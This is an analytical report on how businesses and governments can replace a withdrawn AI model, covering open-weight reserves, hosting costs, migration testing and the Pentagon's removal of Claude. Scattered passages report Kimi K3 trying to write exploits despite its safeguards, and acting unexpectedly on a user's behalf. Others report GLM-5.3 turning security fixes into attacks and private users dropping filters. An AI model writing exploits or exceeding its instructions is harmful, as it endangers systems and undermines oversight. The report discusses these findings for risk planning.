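A customer that moves from Claude to GPT still depends on a developer that could withdraw its model. Published weights remove that dependence. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, stopped selling them, anyone with a copy of the weights could keep running them, including independent hosts. A government could still order hosts and customers to stop, but it would first have to find them.

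An open-weight model offers this protection only once its weights are published. Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. No other host could serve them because only Moonshot had the weights.

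### What the weights leave out

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) lists what people pay for in an AI service besides the model, including the software that manages prompts and calls the model, its tools, search systems that supply current information, the hardware, and promises about uptime and data handling. A company that built its own application already has most of the software, but one that relied on a finished product such as Claude Code has to replace the product as well as the model.

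Running the model also takes serving software, and the most popular packages are vLLM and SGLang. New models don't work everywhere at first. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) found in August that Amazon Bedrock's model import feature accepts only certain designs, so customers couldn't use it to load any of five leading open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Amazon optimised its own open-weight model, Ergo, for its own chips, and it was unclear how easily others would be able to run it at first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

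Open-weight models come with different licences. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra under a permissive licence, according to the cloud company Lambda, while Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. Before relying on a model, a customer should check whether the licence limits commercial use and whether the developer can end it. If the developer can, the customer still faces some of the risk it was trying to avoid.

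Whoever runs the model also has to supply the safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits and attack networks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. This may hardly matter to a hospital that uses the model to draft discharge letters, but a public chatbot would need filters and someone to watch for misuse. Moonshot also acknowledges that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, so an agent built on it should have narrow permissions.

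Finally, someone has to be available to fix the system at any hour. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts, unless the company already has engineers on call who can learn the system.

### The memory sum

The weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised processors that run the model. A model with N parameters (individual learned numbers) stored at b bits each takes Nb/8 bytes, so a trillion parameters at 4 bits each take 500 GB. A common type of server holds eight Nvidia H200 accelerators with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in total.

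| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Left over on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 275 GB | 853 GB |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 628 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 578 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Doesn't fit; needs a second server |

Real files are a few per cent larger, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This makes them faster but doesn't reduce the accelerator memory they need, since the next token may use different parameters.

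The leftover memory mostly holds data for active requests. The model keeps intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose these take 70 kilobytes per token, and software and a safety margin use 128 of the 628 GB. The remaining 500 GB then holds about 7.1 million tokens, enough for 71 conversations of 100,000 tokens each or nearly 1,200 conversations of 6,000.

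A model that barely fits in memory is not much use. vLLM (2026) lists eight H200s as enough for Nemotron 3 Ultra at 16 bits per parameter, but the weights alone would take 1,100 GB, leaving 28 GB for everything else. The deployment guide in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* specifies at least 16.

The customer should download the weights in advance. A 500 GB file takes just over an hour on a one-gigabit connection, but the host site might remove the file or slow down when everyone downloads it at once.

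### How many machines, and what they cost while idle

Suppose an insurer's claims chatbot receives 10 questions a second at its busiest, and for each one the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Taboga gives Kimi K3's speed as about 33 tokens a second, so each reply takes about 30 seconds to write.

requests in progress = 10 × 1,000 ÷ 33 ≈ 300

One server's memory could hold all 300 requests, but its processors might not keep up. Lambda's benchmark of Nemotron 3 Ultra ran 256 requests in parallel. If one server could handle that many at 33 tokens a second each, the insurer would need two servers, plus a third in case one failed. If the requests came from agents and held 100,000 tokens each, memory would limit a server to 71, and the insurer would need five servers plus a spare.

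This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Amazon's standard service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens a second, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. On any server, each request slows down as more arrive. The insurer would have to test with its own traffic.

At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, a server costs about $210,000 a year and three cost $630,000, whether or not anyone uses them. Renting the model by the token costs nothing until it's needed. At Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 ($3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written), each question costs three cents. If traffic averages a third of its peak, renting during a withdrawal as long as Fable 5's nineteen days would cost about $164,000. Keeping the servers in reserve would be cheaper only if withdrawals added up to more than about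 73 days a year.

The insurer could improve on this by using the servers every day for work that can wait, such as summarising old files, and dropping that work in an emergency. It would also be sure of having the hardware, while a rental customer might find every host full. Privacy is another reason to run a model in house. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses are paying extra to run Ergo themselves so that their data stays in house.

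### Renting from an independent host

For most customers, then, the practical reserve is an account with one or two independent hosts. In their AI Ping study, published in May 2026, Li and colleagues counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in late 2025. Hosts differ more than you would expect from their catalogues, but most listed popular models at prices within 5% of the developer's, so the rental sum above shouldn't depend much on which host the insurer chose.

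Speed varied far more, and the developer's own service wasn't always the fastest. Some hosts handled over a million requests and were slow to respond to fewer than 0.3% of them, while others had less traffic and were slow to respond to nearly 5%. Li and colleagues don't publish their threshold for a slow response, so these figures are useful only for comparing hosts. Some hosts also set a shorter context length than others for the same model.

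Compatibility matters most to someone leaving a closed model in a hurry. Of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 supported each tested model through OpenAI's request format, but only 3.6 through Anthropic's. An application written for Claude would therefore have had few hosts to switch to without new code or a router to translate its requests. Some hosts also reported failures badly, for instance by sending an empty reply with a success code. A failover system that counts error codes would miss these failures.

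Choosing the best host for each request cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with official prices and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which does this kind of routing, and the team didn't test whether the replies were equally good. Hosts changed over the three months of data, mostly for the better, so a customer should repeat its tests from time to time.

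### How far behind the open models are

On overall indexes, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first matched each open one. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and a model held in reserve falls another day behind each day until its owner replaces it.

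Other organizations find larger gaps, especially for some skills. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning in September and six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. In the summer, UK AISI had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, with the larger figure for longer attacks. In April, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

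Amazon (2026) published the most useful breakdown by task when it released Ergo.

| Test | Work | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Programming | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| GDPval-AA | Office work | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Opus 5.5, 90.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.3 | Fable 5.2, 76.4 |
| AI SWE (private) | Programming | Ergo, 65.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
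| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | Ergo, 31.5 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | Very long tasks | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

Amazon ran many of these tests itself and has an obvious interest in Ergo ranking well among open models. It has less reason to exaggerate how far closed models lead its own, and on very long tasks that lead is enormous. A customer who switched to an open reserve would lose almost no quality on ordinary office work, but an agent running on that reserve would probably fail most of the time if it had to work alone for many hours.

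Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the dividing line at tasks that take a person about eight hours, below which "either model does the job". That is too generous, because the underlying measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Public tests probably overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Amazon's results fit this pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on DeepSWE, which is public, but scored 27 points below Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private programming tasks. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may leak into training data.

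But an emergency substitute doesn't have to match frontier models. Opus 4.8 kept most of Hua's programmers working in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored it on 11 of the 12 tests in Amazon's comparison. Nemotron 3 Ultra needs much less hardware, but it would be a poor choice for the same job because it scored 3.7 on DeepSWE.

Open models were far cheaper than closed ones of similar ability in 2025, but this advantage shrinks among the most capable models. Kimi K3, for example, uses a lot of tokens. According to Taboga, running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5.

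### How much traffic already avoids the big American laboratories

In the week beginning 20 July 2026, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 23% of the tokens on OpenRouter, down from 62% in January. The other 77% includes other companies' closed models as well as open-weight ones. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic to the four companies' closed models still nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, while the total rose from 7.5 to 58 trillion. GLM-5.2's rapid growth in June was part of the shift in share.

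OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, so its data don't show that three quarters of the world's AI use would survive the loss of those four companies' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's own data, acknowledges that it leaves out enterprise use, models that people run themselves and companies' internal systems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a single host, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, nearly five times OpenRouter's July traffic.

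That last figure is probably better news for emergency planning than the 23%, because it means independent hosts already operate on a large scale. The start-up Lindy reportedly shifted all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save millions of dollars.

### Chinese models

Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen are all Chinese. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. A US bill to stop federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries had not passed by August 2026. Private companies in the United States can therefore generally use these models, but a defence contractor or a public hospital may not be allowed to.

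Where a Chinese model runs greatly affects the risk to confidential data. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so there is good reason not to send confidential files to Moonshot's own service, but a customer that runs Kimi on a server in Ohio sends Moonshot nothing. The weights themselves could still have problems. CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

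The committee compares these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, but removing it then took years and billions of dollars. A company that builds its emergency plan around Kimi might also have to remove it later. Ergo now gives such companies an American alternative, about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's measure.

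### No recall

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.3, because its weights are on an unknown number of machines. Z.ai could publish a corrected version and ask download sites to delete the old one and hosts to stop serving it. Large hosts would probably agree, but people with private copies could ignore the request or never hear of it. The committee found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open models is hard to track, so the authorities couldn't easily warn everyone either.

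Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could already turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Filters on a hosted service might block such requests, but a user who runs the model privately can leave the filters out.

Open weights therefore have mixed implications for the embedding argument. They make a closed model easier to withdraw, because its users can switch to a model that no developer can shut down. But if the dangerous model is itself open-weight, giving its honest users a substitute doesn't stop anyone else from running it. A customer that keeps an open model in reserve also has to handle any recall itself, by following the developer's security notices and knowing which of its machines hold a copy.

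## Testing and adapting the work for a new model

A customer's engineers will have built its application around a different model from the older version, rival's model or open-weight reserve it falls back on. They can change the model's name in a minute, but getting everything that depends on the model to work again takes longer. Some applications need a hundred times as much new code as others.

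### What carries over

| Part of the application | Can the new model use it? | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Usually | Test them and adjust the wording if necessary |
| Tool definitions | After conversion | Translate them into the new developer's format and check the calls |
| Output parsers, which read the model's replies | If the new model keeps to the format | Add examples to the instructions, or make the parser more tolerant |
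| Fine-tuned variants | No | Train the new model on the saved examples |
| Search index | Yes, while its embedding model is available | Otherwise re-encode every document |
| Saved answers to common questions | Yes, unless the old model's flaw may have affected them | Delete suspect answers |
| The host's cache of text it has already processed | No | None, but the first requests cost more |
| Safety filters | Yes, if they run on a separate model | Test them again, and rewrite any that depend on the old model |
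| Agents in mid-task | Partly | Hand over the work so far, or restart |

Filters are easy to overlook when switching models. In *AEGIS* (2025), filtering instructions tuned on GPT-4.1-mini caught 84% of attacks when run on that model, but 15% on GPT-4.1-nano and 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured the work of switching models in open-source software, using thousands of GitHub code changes that mentioned moving off a retired model. The median number of added lines was six for applications that only send instructions to a model, 63 for agents, 155 for applications that search documents and 693 for those with a fine-tuned model. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the simple applications needed seven lines and the other three kinds between 224 and 411, so the exact figures for complex applications are uncertain. Only 8% of the changes that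 named a new model switched to a different developer's model, which probably takes more work.

Changing the model name in an application didn't always restore service, because some replacements rejected the old settings. Some applications also hid the failure. For example, one that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Kim estimates that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date, and only 9% of the late ones came within a week. Some of those applications may have been idle, so these figures don't measure how fast a business could move. Software designed to make models interchangeable made the change smaller than in other complex applications, but it didn't help with timing, and 70% of the developers who had it were still late.

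### How well instructions transfer

Research on reusing one model's instructions with another gives mixed results, partly because studies compare the reused instructions with different alternatives. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a version adapted to the new model. These are the percentages of programming problems solved after a move from GPT-4o.

| Test and new model | GPT-4o | New model, GPT-4o's instructions | New model, adapted instructions |
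|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (easier), o3 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 68.7 | 79.9 |
| CodeContests (harder), o3 | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| CodeContests, Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Someone who has just lost GPT-4o should first compare its score with the unadapted substitute's, though the researchers emphasise the gap between the last two columns. Without adaptation, o3 was good enough to use immediately. Llama scored 22 points below GPT-4o on the easier test, and adapting the instructions recovered half of that loss.

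Other studies tested whether instructions tuned for one model work better on another model than its ordinary instructions. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the tuned instructions helped in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% on a test of logical inference. Such reassuring averages can hide complete failures. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in instructions down to what one model needed. Examples shortened for either of two models worked on all five others, but those shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five.

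Two companies have documented this work in real products. At Amazon, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, moved a system that extracts product details from listings between models. The description of the task carried over well, but the rules about output format needed adapting. They estimate that doing the work by hand takes about 60 person-days per model, while their automated method takes two days of oversight and one to six days of waiting. They give the same 60-day figure for all five models, so it looks more like a planning figure than a measurement.

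The results also raise doubts about whether the 60 days were worth it. On text alone, instructions adapted by experts scored at most 1.6 points higher than unadapted ones on a 100-point accuracy scale, and for one model they scored slightly lower. The automated method gained about half a point on two Claude models but tripled the cost of each request.

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions by hand and with two automated tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the original. A customer replacing a model in a hurry should therefore try the old instructions first and fix whatever breaks, starting with the output format.

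### Search indexes

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A search index stores one for each document so an application can find passages close to a user's question. A separate embedding model usually produces the embeddings, so the index still works if the customer loses only the model that writes the replies. The index becomes a problem when the customer loses all of a developer's models, including the one that made the embeddings.

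Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested ways to keep using an old index and found that a complete move always ends with re-encoding every document, which takes days of processor time for hundreds of millions of documents. Until that is done, an adapter can translate the new model's numbers into the old model's. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes training one on a sample of the documents. In a typical upgrade that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old model put 83% of the relevant documents in the top ten results and the new model put 88% there, but the best adapter put only about 56% there.

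Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter is worth using only if it beats the old model. That standard is right for an upgrade, but after a withdrawal the old embedding model can't encode new questions, so the adapter only has to beat keyword search. Their preferred shortcut, retrieving documents with the old index and re-ranking them with the new model, would fail for the same reason.

### Agents in mid-task

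In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched coding agents between a weaker and a stronger model partway through real programming problems. The new model inherited either the full history of the work or only the files the first model had edited. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Handover | With full history | With edited files only | New model alone from the start |
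|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 60.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 75.4% | 63.6% |

A stronger model that takes over a task from a weaker one does best if it starts again, because the weaker model's mistakes mislead it. With the Claude pair, restarting was also cheaper, at $0.90 a problem against $1.61 for continuing, even including the cost of the abandoned work. A weaker model does better with a record of how the stronger one approached the problem. The substitute for a withdrawn frontier model will usually be weaker, so the customer should normally pass on the full history.

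If the old model was withdrawn for dangerous behaviour, its history may contain the results of that behaviour, and a person should read it before another model continues from it. An agent that has already placed orders can't simply restart. Ganz and colleagues tested only pairs of models from the same developer, and a rival's model may be unable to read all of the history.

### Swapping the model that runs an agent

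A well-designed system can switch language models with almost no work. Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, built the energy-crisis system described in the first section. Each of its 16 economic models has a standard interface, and the language model is not allowed to produce any figures of its own. To test the swap, they repeated eight weekly analyses of the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz with eight different language models, without changing any code.

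Only four of the eight models worked, so a team that picked a substitute at random, without this test, would have had an even chance of choosing one that didn't. The most reliable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took about 26 minutes a week, while two open models took seven to nine minutes and completed roughly twice as many runs of the economic models. All four described the same general course of the crisis.

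A router that chooses a model for each request may also need adapting. Switchcraft, by Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), is a small classifier that predicts which of eight models will make a tool call correctly. It got 78.3% of calls right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. On an older set of models, an earlier router of the same design, trained mostly on chat, got 77.5% of tool calls right, compared with 82.7% for Switchcraft and 83.2% for the best single model. A company that adds agents to a chat service may therefore find that its existing router chooses poorly for them.

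Switchcraft also needs retraining whenever its set of models changes. Collecting the eight models' answers for training cost about $2,300, and the training took 55 minutes on four processors. A team that kept its data could probably retrain it within a day or two and send all requests to one tested substitute in the meantime.

### Four stages of testing

With enough time, a customer can move to a new model in stages and stop at any of them.

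| Stage | What happens | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The new model answers saved requests from real work | The application can't read the replies, the success rate falls by more than the agreed limit, or any error is dangerous |
| Copied traffic | Both models receive live requests, but customers see only the old model's replies | The new model is too slow or expensive, or fails on cases missing from the test set |
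| Small live share | About 5% of customers get the new model | Failures or complaints pass a limit set in advance, or one causes serious harm |
| Full transfer | The share rises in steps to 100% | The same limits apply; return to the previous step |

The test set should include extra examples of rare requests where a mistake would do the most harm. The customer should save the old model's answers with the test set, along with a verdict on each, because nobody can run the old model again after a withdrawal. During the second stage, engineers have to block the new model's tools, or an order copied to it will ship twice. In the third stage, they should assign each customer to one model rather than assigning requests individually. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that changing models for only the last turn of a conversation significantly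 affects the results, sometimes for the better.

In Verint's migration, the first stage eliminated six of eleven candidates. Two couldn't reliably produce the format that the software reads, three weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate of the remaining five, but Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement, partly because it was available in every region Verint needed.

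The stopping rule needs separate test results for each important kind of request, because the average score can rise while performance on some kinds falls. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three successive GPT models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3% of the questions the success rate fell reliably, by at least 20 points. A customer whose work resembles those questions would have a much worse product.

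A low score can also result from the scoring method. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict format rules, but only 0.04 points below when the scorer ignored small differences in layout, so a more tolerant parser might have recovered nearly all of that loss. Agarwal and colleagues found a larger problem with a standard program for checking tool calls, which passed 35% of one model's calls. Their corrected version passed 86% of the same calls. Someone should read a few of a substitute's failed responses before rejecting it.

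### How many cases to test

Suppose that the old model succeeds 95% of the time and the customer wants to notice if the new one succeeds only 92% of the time. The customer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of cases for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

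Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the 5% and 80% requirements. With success rates of 0.95 and 0.92, n is about 1,055. A service with 10,000 requests a day that sends 5% of them to the new model would collect that many requests in about two days, but one with 1,000 requests a day would need three weeks.

Running both models on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that this cut the number by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models, which would bring 1,055 down to about 490. The customer then needs to look only at cases where one model succeeded and the other failed, as in the test proposed by *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). Suppose the old model got 28 of 40 such cases right and the new one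 got the other 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new one would happen less than 1% of the time, so the customer should stop. The customer should also set the number of cases beforehand, since checking after every answer makes false alarms more likely.

These figures are valid only if the scoring is accurate. Verint used a language model as a judge, and on the company's own questions the judge accepted about 90% of correct answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. Those rates are rough because they come from a small hand-checked sample. At those rates, if true accuracy fell from 95% to 92%, measured accuracy would fall only from 87.9% to 86.3%, and detecting the change would take about 7,000 cases for each model by the same formula. A few hundred answers checked by people may be more useful than several thousand checked by an inaccurate judge.

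### What to skip in an emergency

About 70 cases per model are enough to detect a drop as large as one from 95% to 80%. At three minutes each, one person could check the substitute's answers in half a day. A more precise comparison, with 1,055 answers to check, would take 53 hours and can wait until the substitute is running.

Rewriting the instructions to gain a few points can wait too. In the first section's invented figures, the loss is 60 for a day with no AI and 10 for a day with the substitute. If better instructions would reduce that 10 to 7, delaying the switch by a day to write them would lose an extra 50, and saving 3 a day would take 17 days to make up for it. Engineers can write them while customers use the substitute. They can also postpone adjusting the substitute's style and cost. The comparison on copied traffic is usually impossible after a withdrawal, because the old model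 is no longer available.

This reasoning fails where a bad answer is worse than no answer. Before an agent touches real accounts, someone must check its tool calls in a copy of the system, where they can't affect those accounts. Every application needs a check that it can read the new model's replies and that it reports errors openly. The customer also has to test the new model for the flaw that caused the old one's withdrawal. Some uses need official approval before they can restart.

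Rare, serious errors are the hardest to rule out quickly. If a substitute handles 300 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The hospital that sorts 600 patient messages a day could then mishandle six a day, so nurses should keep reading the messages until the substitute has a much longer record. Running the test set on the most likely substitute every month would build some of that record in advance. Few developers seem to prepare this way, since only 4.5% of the code changes Kim collected mentioned any evaluation or test suite.

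## Replacing a model that needs official approval

Some organisations can't use a substitute until an official has approved it, however well it does in tests. The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) faced this problem in 2026 when it ordered the removal of Claude, until then the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks.

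### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 27 February Hegseth declared on X that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) notes that this label is typically reserved for US adversaries. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March.

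CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that on 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them on defence work.

One of the Pentagon's reasons was a fear that Anthropic might suddenly withdraw its model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch.

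The Pentagon, however, kept using Claude in the war with Iran while it prepared replacements, so it had months of overlap that an emergency wouldn't allow.

### How long people expected it to take

Early estimates ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mostly because people were talking about different stages.

| Stage | Estimate | Who gave it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | "Simple" | An unnamed source close to Palantir | Palantir hosted Claude and had military contracts to protect |
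| Starting to move operations in Iran off Claude | More than a month | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Worked for the department that had ordered the change |
| Removing Claude everywhere | Six months | Hegseth | Had ordered the removal |
| Getting approval for ordinary software such as Microsoft Office | "Months and months and months" | Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official | None obvious |
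| Recertifying a new system that replaces an existing one | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Works for the government, and could gain or lose business from the change |

Stanley's estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Saunders gave his to the news agency Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times. According to that report, installing the new model was the smaller part of the job because Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One source expected that Palantir would have to change the model and rebuild parts of the software.

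Kahn told Scientific American that the Pentagon's Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon, and that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent. In that respect, the Pentagon's use was simpler than many companies'. A system in which the model acted on its own would presumably need a longer review.

### Checking for the wrong mistakes

Approving a replacement model doesn't prepare staff to use it. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers to check, and Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to hand too much judgment to a machine, and expects a somewhat higher risk of it early in the transition. The heaviest users are the most exposed, since they know the old model's faults best and have built the most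 elaborate workflows around it.

A more accurate replacement could be more dangerous for a while if analysts don't yet know which errors to look for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude makes five errors in every 100 intelligence summaries. Four are of a kind that analysts know to look for, such as naming the wrong military unit. They catch 90% of those but only 20% of any other kind, so they miss 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 errors per 100 summaries. The replacement makes only four errors, but one is of the familiar kind and three are wrong dates, which nobody is looking for. The analysts now miss 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5 errors, about twice as many as before. If they learn to catch 90% of the wrong dates too, they will miss only 0.4.

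People working alone could be slow to learn a new model's faults. An analyst who reads 20 summaries a day would see a fault that affects 1% of them about once a week, and might not recognise it. Twenty-five analysts who pooled their notes would have about five examples a day. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that 25 Pentagon "power users" began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March. The reported aim was to find out which model they preferred, but a list of each model's typical errors would have been more useful to everyone else. Until such a list exists, staff should fully check a random sample of the new model's answers, and not just the parts where the old model went wrong.

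### How the deadline slipped

Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been 27 August. Davies's memo of 6 March moved the deadline to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

Passing the order down took up much of that time. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks after the April memo. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a notice asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who first learned from the notice had 23 days for the inventory and 54 days in total, instead of the nominal 180. Breaking Defense points out that the inventory alone could be difficult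 because purchased software may have models hidden inside it.

Some of the people carrying out the order also delayed it on purpose. The report in Air Force Times described staff as "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude, and said the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. They had little reason to hurry, because they thought Claude was the better product and didn't regard it as dangerous. A withdrawal over a serious safety flaw might meet less resistance, but only if the people using the model believed the flaw was real.

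Davies could also grant exemptions for critical national security work where no viable alternative existed. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that exempted use could continue past the six months. The rule is reasonable in a contract dispute but would work badly in a safety emergency. In March no other model was publicly known to be running on the classified networks, so units there could easily have argued that they had no alternative. A dangerous model could then stay longest in the most sensitive systems because nobody had approved a replacement.

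### What had happened by December

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the first of two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

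The Pentagon arranged replacements quickly but took longer to start using them. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post in February. By May, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department had agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all eight are substitutes for Claude, because some, such as Oracle, mainly supply computing.

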